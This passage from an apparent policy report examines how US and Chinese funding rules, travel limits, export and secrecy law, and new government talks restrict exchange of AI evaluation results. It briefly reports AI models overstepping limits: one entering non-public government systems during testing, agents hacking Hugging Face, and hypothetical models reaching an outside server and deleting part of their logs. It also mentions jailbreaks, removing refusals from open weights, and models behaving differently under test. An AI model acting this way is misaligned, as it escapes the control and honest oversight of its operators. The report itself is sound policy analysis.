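Funding conditions restrict only people who take the money, but most American university scientists do. The Pentagon's conditions are already in force. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the 2025 defense act bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with institutions on the Pentagon's Section 1286 list, which is separate from the list of Chinese military companies. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that the 2026 act extended the restrictions by a year and that the Pentagon can still grant waivers case by case.

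The National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides about a quarter of the federal money for basic research at American universities, plans to go further. It used to weigh the risks of each project, but in July 2026 it announced a planned ban on using its money to collaborate with organizations on US restricted-party lists. The ban would cover 12 lists, including the Entity List, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*.

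NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* would bar the lead researchers on a grant from working with a listed organization or its employees on the funded project. They also could not hold a position at a listed organization or accept research money from one while the grant lasted. They and their university would have to certify this when they applied.

The plan would change what a listing means. *正听丨NSF涉华实体禁令严重损害中美科技合作* (胡, 2026), a commentary in a Chinese official newspaper, points out that neither the Entity List nor the Pentagon's 1260H list prohibits joint research. The newspaper has a political interest in the argument, but its reading of the Entity List matches BIS's guidance on fundamental research.

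The table shows how the plan would apply to an American professor with an NSF grant, assuming everyone involved is free to publish the results.

| What the professor wants to do | US export law | NSF's July 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Use the grant to study refusal rates with a BAAI researcher | No license needed for the results | Prohibited |
| Use the grant for the same study with a Tsinghua researcher | No license needed for the results | Allowed, unless Tsinghua is listed |
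| Do the study with BAAI using other money | No license needed for the results | Allowed, if none of the money comes from a listed organization |
| Take an unpaid visiting post at BAAI | Depends on what the professor shares there | Prohibited while the grant lasts |
| Listen to a BAAI researcher's conference talk | No license needed | Probably allowed |

A July 2026 article on the Chinese news site ifeng did not find Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang universities listed under their own names. American professors could therefore still work with several of China's strongest universities. Sichuan and Sun Yat-sen universities do appear on the lists.

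The professor's university might be more cautious than the table suggests. NSF has not defined "collaboration", and the law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns that the term could include joint papers, visiting scholars and data sharing. A university that recklessly signs a false certification could be liable under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Steptoe recommends that universities have a central office check NSF applications rather than let professors prepare them alone.

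That advice makes sense for a university with hundreds of grants. It also means that an administrator who knows little about AI testing may decide whether a joint paper is worth the risk. The administrator gains nothing if the paper succeeds, but may have to explain to investigators why the university approved it.

NSF intended the ban to start with the 2027 fiscal year, which began on October 1, 2026. In November it dropped some wider changes to its grant rules, including one that would have made grants easier to cancel (Knott's *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules*, 2026). The limits on collaboration were still a proposal on December 4, and were weaker than changes NSF had put forward earlier (McKenzie's *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, 2026). Research groups told NSF that the limits could still discourage work that benefits the United States.

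Universities began to prepare months earlier. The University of Rochester's *NSF policy restricting collaborations with certain foreign entities* told researchers to review their planned collaborations before the ban took effect. The University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page warned that NSF was already applying the restrictions in some reviews. The restrictions could therefore make it harder for a researcher to get a grant even before NSF had finished writing them.

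These restrictions would not apply to the Californian evaluator if it took no federal money, but they might apply to professors on loan to it from universities and to any university co-author. If just one of five authors had a federal grant, that could be enough to prevent BAAI from co-authoring the paper.

### Pressure on Chinese researchers

In March 2025, the Chinese government reportedly advised leading AI executives not to travel to the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* cites reported fears of data leaks, technology theft and staff poaching as the reasons. An executive could in principle ignore this advice, but the company would probably face consequences.

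In May 2026, Bloomberg reported a stricter system under which people doing strategically important AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before any trip abroad. Business Today's *China clamps down on overseas travel for top AI executives* (2026) says that officials selected people based on their importance to national technology goals rather than their job titles, and that the rule covered startup founders and senior researchers. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026).

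If the report is right, the people who know most about a Chinese model's dangerous abilities are also the least free to travel. A researcher who needs approval to attend a conference next year also has a reason to avoid an unusual email exchange with an American tester now, since officials might ask about it.

Video calls and written exchanges do not require travel, but early contact between rival institutions depends heavily on trust. Two testers may need to meet in person several times before either will admit a weakness in their own methods.

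Official warnings about foreigners add to the pressure on Chinese researchers. China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, opened a public account on the messaging app WeChat in August 2023 with a call for all of society to help counter espionage. It has since warned that foreign spies may pose as academics or consultants to approach researchers. These warnings and China's broadly worded espionage law give Chinese scientists good reason to question the motives of American evaluators they don't know.

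Chinese researchers can also get into trouble for cooperating too openly with an American institution during a dispute. When CAST refused to credit NeurIPS papers, researchers could still attend the conference, but doing so would have meant ignoring a boycott that their own professional bodies supported. An American evaluator who proposes a joint submission may not notice this risk.

### Evidence that researchers are holding back

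The number of joint papers roughly indicates how much contact has changed. The Wire China reports that Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney analyzed 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years and found that AI collaboration between the two countries peaked in 2019. 胡 cites a November 2025 study by the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, which found that joint papers by Chinese and American authors fell by 20% between 2017 and 2024.

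An older analysis from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research data, had less gloomy results. It found that the number of AI papers coauthored by US and Chinese researchers had risen by 3%, much more slowly than before, and that each country was still the other's top partner in the field. The studies' results may differ partly because they covered different years and used different databases.

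The decline that began around 2019 fits the timing of the China Initiative, but none of these counts can separate the effect of fear from other causes. The pandemic stopped travel, visas became harder to get, and Chinese laboratories now need less help from abroad.

Interviews reveal more about motives but cover far fewer people. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University who worked on NeurIPS 2025, told The Wire China that people now worry about "whether they should even give a talk at Chinese universities". A professor at an American public university said he limits contact with Chinese colleagues to avoid unwanted scrutiny, although all his research is public. He also finds it very hard to attract applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

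Carnegie Endowment (2025) found a similar pattern among Chinese-origin AI researchers. Most of those already in the United States were staying, but a larger share of talented researchers seemed to be choosing to remain in China from the start, though data on this second group was limited. If the trend continues, fewer people will have colleagues and friends in both countries' laboratories, and those people would be well placed to arrange an exchange of evaluation results.

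Losing collaboration probably harms research. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (2024) reports that the two countries' joint AI papers have more impact than their separate work. This does not prove that collaboration made the papers better, since the strongest scientists may also find it easiest to attract foreign partners.

There is very little direct evidence on AI evaluators. They are a small group, and a private exchange of test results would not appear in a count of papers. Nonprofits without federal grants have less to fear from NSF than professors do, but evaluators often depend on American developers for access to closed models. A developer that has accused Chinese companies of copying its models might not want its testers to work closely with a Chinese laboratory. The risk of losing access could deter an evaluator more than any funding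 rule, but it would be hard to document because nobody has to put a warning in writing.

### The security case for scrutiny

Chinese intelligence officers have used academic exchange as cover. In 2017, Xu Yanjun of the Ministry of State Security arranged for an engineer at GE Aviation, an American jet engine maker, to give a talk at a university in Nanjing. Xu then pressed the engineer for details of the company's engine technology. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

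An invitation to speak about AI testing could work the same way. The public talk might cover refusal rates, and people at dinner might then ask how the evaluator gets a model's best cyber score. The evaluator might not find those questions suspicious, because an honest tester would ask them too. OFAC gave a related warning in its letter on the Beirut conference, saying that sanctioned people had used conferences "to recruit and collect intelligence on attendees".

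Open research can also help a rival's military without any spying. In September 2025, the House committee on competition with China reported finding more than 1,400 papers from the previous two years that had both Pentagon funding and Chinese partners. Over half involved organizations tied to China's defense research and industry. The committee favors tighter restrictions, and a joint paper is not proof that anything secret was shared. Still, the Pentagon has an obvious reason not to fund research that helps the Chinese military.

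Universities do not dispute the threat. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) acknowledged the danger of economic espionage in the same document in which it opposed the SAFE Research Act as too broad. The AAU argues that existing disclosure rules and risk reviews are working. According to AIP, universities also told Congress that judging each project separately lets Americans learn where China is ahead. This argument is strong for AI testing because each side wants to know what the other's models can do.

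Reviewing projects one at a time takes trained staff, and the universities themselves noted that the agencies were losing many of them. Applying a list takes much less work, but a list is a poor guide to how sensitive a project is. Under NSF's July plan, a professor could not use a grant to publish refusal rates with BAAI, but could use it to develop new cyberattack tests with an unlisted Chinese university if no other rule prevented it.

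## Government talks and the authority to share results

Government officials do not need a federal grant or a conference's permission to talk to their counterparts in the other country. An exchange between governments would also spare an evaluator in California and a laboratory in Shanghai much of the legal and personal risk of arranging one themselves. The two governments first held formal talks on AI in May 2024, but they are not known to have exchanged test results. Their public accounts of the meetings up to November 2026 mention no such exchange, though one could have happened in secret.

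### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and China sent officials from its foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. Afterward, the United States said it had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, and China said it had protested American restrictions on its AI industry. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

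The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in January 2025. Asia Society thinks this was mainly because generalists ran the talks, rather than institutions that could test advanced models and had authority over them. Politics probably mattered too, since a new president who wanted the talks could have found other staff to run them.

Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Beijing in May 2026. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, they agreed to launch a dialogue between the governments. China announced this as a formal result of the summit, but the United States issued no matching statement. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes a similar difference across the whole summit, where the United States publicized deals and China publicized a doctrine.

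The new talks began in September, with Treasury Secretary Bessent leading the American side. Quartz (2026) described them in July as the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump. Xi then visited Washington from September 23 to 25. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but that both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

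In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be an exchange of methods. For example, American officials could explain that they give a model ten attempts at each task, without revealing how any model performed.

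Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment does not oblige either side to test a model or share a result.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. On November 24, after the Shenzhen meeting, a Caixin picture caption still described the next session as due that month. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

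### The two governments' accounts

Testing appears only in the American account of the agenda. The table compares what each government has said about the dialogue and the channel.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits; Bessent later added testing before release and human control | Risks and benefits |
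| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | A direct line for alerts about serious incidents involving either country's models | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists AI seventh. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's English-language list calls it AI. The difference probably matters little.

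The missing reference to testing matters more because, if CAISI asked the Shanghai AI Laboratory to explain its test methods, the laboratory's managers could not cite a published Chinese commitment to discuss them. Bessent's expectation may reflect something Chinese officials accepted in private, or only what Washington hoped to discuss.

The governments also describe the setting differently. China's Commerce Ministry said the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent presented it as a new dialogue begun at Trump's direction, alongside new boards for trade and investment, as Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports. Trade officials on both sides meet often, which gives the AI talks regular access to senior people,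 but the link to trade also means a tariff dispute could easily delay discussions of model testing.

### The incident channel

The channel began as an American proposal. On September 20, after meeting Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent told reporters that the United States had suggested a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. Both governments announced the channel within a week.

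The United States and China have published very little about how their AI incident channel will work. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

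| Question | What officials have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | In September, a threat to national security; in November, a "serious" incident | How serious an incident must be, and who judges |
| Who operates the channel? | Either government can alert the other | Which agency sends and receives alerts on each side |
| What does a warning contain? | Notice of an incident involving the sender's models | Whether it must name the model, explain the cause or include test results |
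| What happens next? | Nothing specific | Whether the recipient must reply, investigate or keep the warning confidential |
| Is it operating? | In November, Bessent still spoke of establishing it | When it will start |

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show why the trigger matters. In June, during internal training and testing, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached individual patients' records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

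Both incidents involved American models, and neither was an attack on China. The Australian case would probably not meet a trigger limited to threats to national security. It might meet one that covered any serious incident involving an American model, because a Chinese developer could learn from the case that its own models might escape in the same way. The Hugging Face attack could also matter to China because a Chinese company that saw similar traffic on its network might mistake it for an American government operation.

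In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack common criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. In a separate step, the two militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, but neither government has explained which communication line it would use if it could not tell whether a rogue model or a foreign army was responsible for an incident.

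Earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing have a poor record. Lim and Kok (2026) recall in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They also quote Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, who thinks both countries could easily set up an AI alert channel but questions whether they would use it effectively.

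The developers' absence is a practical weakness because an AI company will usually learn of an incident first, and a government can only warn the other side about what its companies report. Anthropic promised in June to tell the US government quickly about significant jailbreaks, but other developers may not have made the same promise. A company may also hesitate to report an incident if it knows the report could reach the Chinese government.

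### Who can test and who can decide

Asia Society attributes the lack of progress to a gap between expertise and authority. The people who know how to test models are mostly different from those who can make decisions for their governments. A summit results in what Asia Society calls "a channel, not a process". It accepts that distrust and competition are more fundamental obstacles, but argues that the gap explains why little follows even when both presidents want something to happen.

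The two systems divide the work roughly as follows:

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI, the national laboratories, the National Security Agency (NSA) | The Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, the research institute CAICT |
| Regulation and industrial policy | The Commerce Department | The internet regulator, the industry ministry, the planning commission |
| Judging security risks | The NSA, the National Cyber Director, the civilian cybersecurity agency | The state-security and police ministries, the army |
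| Negotiating | The Treasury, the State Department | The foreign and commerce ministries |
| Final political decision | The President | Xi and the senior party leadership |

Treasury Secretary Bessent can get a decision from Trump, but his department has little experience with AI, and Asia Society expects his small staff to be stretched. CAISI has the most testing experience of any civilian government body, but it cannot commit the government to anything. The NSA has expertise and influence, but Beijing would be talking to an American intelligence agency.

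On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry can discuss principles but lacks the rank to direct the ministries that control AI companies and data. Vice Premier He Lifeng oversees trade talks with the United States, and another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the internet regulator. A Chinese negotiator might have to satisfy all three men's organizations before promising to share evaluation scores.

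China's technical institutions have at least produced documents that the two sides could discuss. In September 2025, a national standards committee and the country's cyber emergency center issued a second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control as well as cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and grades risks by severity. Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official classification of advanced AI risks. American testers could compare those grades with their own thresholds without either side releasing a result.

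The gap is probably not the whole explanation. CAISI has no more authority when it deals with Britain, yet the two countries' testing bodies published a joint report on Kimi K3 in July. A body with little formal power can evidently exchange results with an ally its government trusts. But Britain also has a government testing body that resembles CAISI, while China has a network whose members test separately, so the comparison supports both trust and similar institutions as explanations.

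Asia Society expects any lasting arrangement to take at least one to two years, with experts discussing tests under the supervision of diplomats and security officials. It suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be easier to start with than cyberattacks, because neither government wants other countries or criminals to acquire biological or nuclear weapons. But US law restricts the details of biological and nuclear tests especially tightly, so officials might easily agree on the subject and then be unable to exchange much beyond scores and refusal rates.

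### Who could release an American result

Which official can release a result depends on what the result contains and how the government got it. CAISI and its superiors in the Commerce Department could release an unclassified score from CAISI's own tests of a Chinese open-weight model. They have already published several such scores, so sharing them privately with China would add little.

Results from closed American models are harder to release because CAISI tests them under agreements with their developers. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so CAISI would probably need Anthropic's consent before telling Chinese officials how it got the best performance from an Anthropic model.

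Before the government can share a classified result, such as a score from the NSA's cyber benchmark, an official must either declassify it or approve its disclosure in classified form. Executive Order 13526, issued by President Obama in 2009, generally lets the official who classified the information, or that official's successor or supervisor, declassify it. The NSA's director could presumably declassify a score this way, and the President could order its release.

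Separate rules govern the sharing of results that are still classified. For military information, the National Disclosure Policy sets limits for each country, and a committee led by the Pentagon considers exceptions. The benefit to the United States must be worth at least as much as the information, and the recipient must protect the information to substantially the same degree as the United States does. American officials could hardly assume that China would do so. The Director of National Intelligence oversees the rules for sharing intelligence.

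The 2009 order has an emergency exception that could suit the incident channel. An agency head may disclose classified information to people who would not normally qualify if this is necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the country. An official could use the exception to warn Beijing that a model was attacking hospitals, but not to compare thresholds every three months.

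Export controls restrict a government agency less than a private evaluator. A federal agency may be able to use License Exception GOV, which covers exports that carry out a lawful US program with a foreign government. In theory, the Californian evaluator could give a controlled transcript to CAISI and ask it to pass it on to Shanghai, but only if CAISI had such a program and no other law prohibited the transfer.

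Sharing military technical data with China would require a decision by the President. A 1990 law passed after the Tiananmen Square killings suspended licenses for sending military items to China. To lift the suspension, the President must report to Congress that doing so is in the national interest. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has repeatedly renewed in spending laws, has barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from funding bilateral work with China unless the office first certifies that the work carries no risk of transferring sensitive technology or data. The amendment does not cover CAISI or the Treasury.

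American law could also restrict how the US government shares Chinese results it receives. Under the 2009 executive order on classified information, officials presume that leaking information a foreign government gave in confidence would damage national security. If Beijing confidentially reported a jailbreak that worked on several models, the US government might classify the report, and CAISI could then have trouble passing it to the American developers who need to fix their models.

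### Who would have to approve a Chinese release

A Chinese delegation would need approval from its political superiors and from whoever controls the result, such as the ministry that ordered the test or the company that owns the model. If the result was classified, the secrecy rules would also apply.

China's internet regulator would also have a say over sharing important data, and its Commerce Ministry over sharing restricted technology. The vulnerability rules would complicate an incident warning most, because they contain no obvious exception for telling a foreign government about an undisclosed flaw, though senior leaders could presumably authorize it.

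Approval might therefore take longest for the most useful warnings. Suppose the Shanghai laboratory found that a model was exploiting an unknown flaw in American hospital software. It could tell the software's maker immediately, but it might need approval from the industry, state-security and foreign ministries before warning the US government. Officials could shorten the wait by agreeing in advance on a form that stated the affected sector and the urgency but did not describe the flaw.

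### The amended science agreement

The two governments have a 1979 agreement on scientific cooperation. On December 13, 2024, they signed a protocol that amended the agreement and extended it for five years from August 27, 2024. The US rule on bulk personal data exempts transfers that the agreement authorizes, so the agreement could matter for AI testing.

The amendment made the agreement less suitable for that purpose. The State Department said the new version covered only basic research and would not facilitate the development of critical and emerging technologies, which the US government says include AI. The amendment also strengthened provisions on researcher safety, openness and equal access to data. Equal access would be useful to testers, who need assurance that the other side will send as much data as it receives.

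Whether the agreement could cover an evaluation depends on what counts as developing a technology. A joint study of why models refuse some requests and answer others could qualify as basic research. A study of how to get a model's highest score on a cyber evaluation would be harder to defend as basic research, because a developer could use the same technique to improve the model. American officials who wanted a test program could argue that it was basic research, but the 2024 wording would give cautious lawyers a good reason to refuse.

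The agreement also does not replace an export license or declassify anything. Agencies usually work under it through separate arrangements with foreign counterparts, so CAISI or its parent, NIST, would still have to find a Chinese body willing and able to sign such an arrangement.

### Supporters and critics of the talks

Supporters think the talks can provide information that neither side can get alone. Testing a Chinese open-weight model does not show CAISI what went wrong in the developer's laboratory before release. Chinese officials know even less about unreleased American models. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires only an admission that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. Named contacts and agreed categories of incident could help the two governments establish the facts of an incident before either reacts.

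Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting by sharing limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even that. Fudan University (2026) calls the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. George Chen, of the advisory firm The Asia Group, expects substance only after the two sides have built trust.

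Critics in Washington worry about what China would do with the information. On September 8, less than two weeks before Bessent proposed the alert system, the NSA and two other agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation "groundless". An official who then offered to explain American test methods to Beijing would have had to show that doing so would not help those firms.

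Another fear is that talks will slow American developers. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, supports dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Exchanging warnings would hardly delay a release, so this objection applies mainly to commitments the two governments have not yet made.

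Asia Times reports that some Chinese commentators think Washington sought the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI, and that it will tighten its controls anyway. Beijing also objects to measures that could stop its companies from catching up. If American officials proposed a common testing threshold, their Chinese counterparts might reasonably ask whether it would hold back only the country that had not yet crossed it.

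In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would take the talks well beyond warnings, and the two governments start from different positions. China requires safety assessments before launch for most public chatbots, while American testing is voluntary.

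## Which evaluation information can still cross

Scores, outlines of test methods and brief warnings can legally pass between the United States and China now, but transcripts containing working attack code or dangerous biological information mostly cannot. The law is unclear on jailbreak wording and the techniques behind a high score, and testers have their own reasons to keep both private.

### The seven parts in turn

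Headline scores are the easiest results to exchange, unless one of the governments has classified them. The tester's contract with the model's developer is often the most restrictive barrier, so the developer's consent matters more than any license.

An outline of the test method can also be shared, and so can most of the details if the recipient is not on the Entity List. An American who wants to share the method with BAAI or Zhipu, which are on the list, would have to publish it or release it for a technical standard, because BIS will probably refuse a license. A Chinese tester may need a license from the Chinese government if the method includes a new way of finding software flaws.

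Private test questions rarely pass between the United States and China, partly because of the law and partly because sharing a question can spoil the test. Some biology questions would also need a US license or declassification. Both sides already have the public questions.

Whether a transcript can cross depends on what the model wrote. A tester can send a transcript full of refusals after removing personal details. A transcript with a protocol for a listed virus needs a US license, and one with a working exploit may also need a license. If a Chinese transcript exposes an undisclosed software flaw, the tester has to remove that part or wait until the flaw is public.

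Testers in both countries can report how often a jailbreak works. The safest recipient for the prompt itself is the developer of the model it works on, although an American tester would have to determine whether export controls allow it before sending the prompt to a developer such as Zhipu.

Secrecy rules are the usual barrier to sharing a judgment that a model crossed a threshold. Either country may classify the judgment, and China may also restrict it as a work secret. The judgment is of little use unless the recipient knows where the threshold lies.

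A tester can send an incident warning today if the warning omits the technical cause. Warning the other government is slower, because the incident channel is not known to be working yet and a Chinese laboratory may need official approval.

| Part of the result | Can it cross now? | Best route | Tightest barrier | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline scores | Yes, unless classified | Publication or email | Confidentiality agreements | The developer consents |
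| Test method | An outline can; details depend on the recipient | Publication or standards work | The Entity List, for BAAI and Zhipu | BIS clarifies what it controls or grants a license |
| Test questions | Public ones only, in most cases | Shared public benchmarks | Spoiling the test; export law for some biology | The owner retires the questions, and BIS licenses any controlled ones |
| Full transcripts | Harmless ones can | Edited extracts | US export law; China's vulnerability rules | The tester removes dangerous content, or the flaw becomes public |
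| Safeguard bypasses | Success rates can; wording is uncertain | A private report to the affected developer | Unclear law in both countries | BIS and China's industry ministry publish guidance |
| Judgment on the threshold | Yes, unless secret | A published report | Classification; work secrets | Officials release the judgment and the threshold |
| Incident warnings | Yes, without the technical cause | A direct message to those affected | No working government channel; Chinese approval rules | The governments name contacts and agree on a form |

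### The invented example, completed

Suppose the Californian evaluator and the Shanghai laboratory exchange whatever evaluation information they can, under the generous assumptions that the laboratory is not on the Entity List, both models' developers consent, and no Chinese ministry objects.

| Part of the result | California sends | Shanghai sends | What they hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline scores | 62% on cyber tasks, 71% on biology | 48% on cyber tasks, 66% on biology | Nothing |
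| Test method | Ten attempts, safeguards off, and the fact that a prompting technique raised the cyber score by a third | Three attempts, safeguards on, prompts in Chinese | The technique itself |
| Test questions | A list of topics | A list of topics | All the private questions |
| Full transcripts | A sample of refusals | A sample of refusals | Attack code, and the run that exposes a flaw in office software |
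| Safeguard bypasses | How often its two phrasings work | How often its phrasing works | The wording, except from the affected developers |
| Judgment on the threshold | Over its cyber threshold, under its biology threshold, with a description of both | Under both of its thresholds, with a description of both | Nothing |
| Incident warnings | In one run the model reached an outside server | In one run the model deleted part of its log | Any unrepaired flaw that made this possible |

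The laboratory reports the flaw in the office software to the software's maker instead.

The comparison changes once each side knows the other's method. If the prompting technique raised the American model's cyber score by a third, the model would have scored about 47% without it, slightly below the Chinese model's 48%. The Californian evaluator also allowed more attempts and turned the safeguards off, both of which usually raise a score. The Shanghai laboratory can therefore work out, without seeing the technique, that the American model may be the weaker of the two at cyberattacks even though its headline score was higher.

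The comparison is still rough because the two sides used different tasks. They could improve it by running ExploitBench with the same number of attempts and the same safeguard settings, then swapping scores. If the Chinese developer later published the model's weights, the evaluator could also run the model in California on its private tasks without showing them to anyone in China.

### Publishing scores and methods

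The simplest route is to publish, which lets American developers compare Chinese results with their own. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, wrote its own tests for extreme risks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to what his company had found. According to Asia Society, in July 2025 the laboratory also published a framework for managing the risks of advanced AI, written with the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI.

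Evaluation scores can reach the other country before the model does. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's results on two cyber tests, ExploitBench and CyberGym, but held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Americans who read the scores during those two weeks could not download the model to check them.

American officials also publish methods. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* is draft guidance for testing language models and was open for comment until March 2026. Under the center's new name, NIST has since released a draft on measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves people's performance at a task, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027. NIST has also issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing. The Shanghai laboratory can read all of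 this, even though the center now publishes little about American models.

Published evaluation results can mislead because the publisher chooses what to include. A developer can announce a flattering score without saying how many attempts it took, and a reader abroad has no right to demand that number.

### Testing the other side's open-weight models

Anyone testing an open-weight model can choose the questions and keep them from the developer. If the tester publishes a report, the developer can also learn from the results. Z.ai could learn from CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, for example, that none of 31 public attacks had hijacked its model when it worked as an agent, and that the best public jailbreak tended to make the model's answers to malicious cyber requests less detailed.

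This method can miss protections that a company may add to its online service. CAISI warns that testing through that service may therefore give different results, especially for safeguards. A more serious problem is that anyone who runs the weights can remove the model's refusals, so a good refusal score gives little assurance about an attacker with some technical skill.

Testing across borders can also reveal model behavior that varies by language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, it found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic. Chinese testers may be equally good at spotting how American models fail in Chinese. They can test American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss for these failures, but not the strongest closed models.

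### Joint reports and technical standards

Experts from both countries have contributed to international reports. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, from May 2024, involved 30 countries, including the United States and China, and a full edition followed in 2025. Bucknall and colleagues treat it as a kind of literature review. The countries shared a reading of published research, which can help the two governments agree on what the evidence shows but does not give either of them a new test result.

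The two countries could exchange more detailed information through standards work because US export rules exclude some unpublished technology released for that purpose. In January 2026, a NIST report listed testing methods and metrics among the areas that urgently need AI standards. China could start from its own AI Safety Governance Framework. Because these are separate national documents, each side can so far only read the other's.

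The two countries may agree on enough to begin exchanging evaluation results. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 44 government and company documents from both countries and found at least moderate overlap on every major risk they tracked except privacy. But this evidence is dated, because they collected the documents in April 2024 and one of the main American ones, an executive order on AI, has since been rescinded.

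James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China and now works at the Center for European Policy Analysis, also favors standards. At a Brookings event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he rejected arms control as a model for now because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate over.

### Tests in a third country

A third country can help when neither side trusts the other's testers. The nearest recent example is the British and American test of Kimi K3 in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI published their results a week after Moonshot released the model and before its planned release of the weights. They reported that Kimi K3 did not achieve full control of the target program on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. They said they could run only some of their tests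 because of how the model was hosted.

Britain is a close American ally, so it was not a neutral party in that test. A neutral version might use a laboratory in Singapore as the intermediary. The Californian evaluator and the Shanghai laboratory would each send their private tasks to the Singapore laboratory, which would run both sets on both models and return only the scores. According to Bucknall and colleagues, early experiments suggest that a secure test environment can keep the questions private. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools of this kind.

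A laboratory in Singapore would help more with trust than with the law, since both countries' export rules would still apply. It would also need permission from American developers to use their closed models, which they would be more likely to give if the laboratory had no Chinese owner.

### Private expert dialogues

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts "Track 2". In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years taking part in such a dialogue on AI and national security, discusses both countries' concerns about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Scientists from China and the West went further in another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, when they agreed in Beijing in 2024 on "red lines" that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human help and deceiving regulators.

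Participants in these talks share worries, priorities and possible thresholds. The talks are also a good place to discuss testing problems that neither side has solved. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested exchanges on how to test a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, and how to build a test environment that can contain it.

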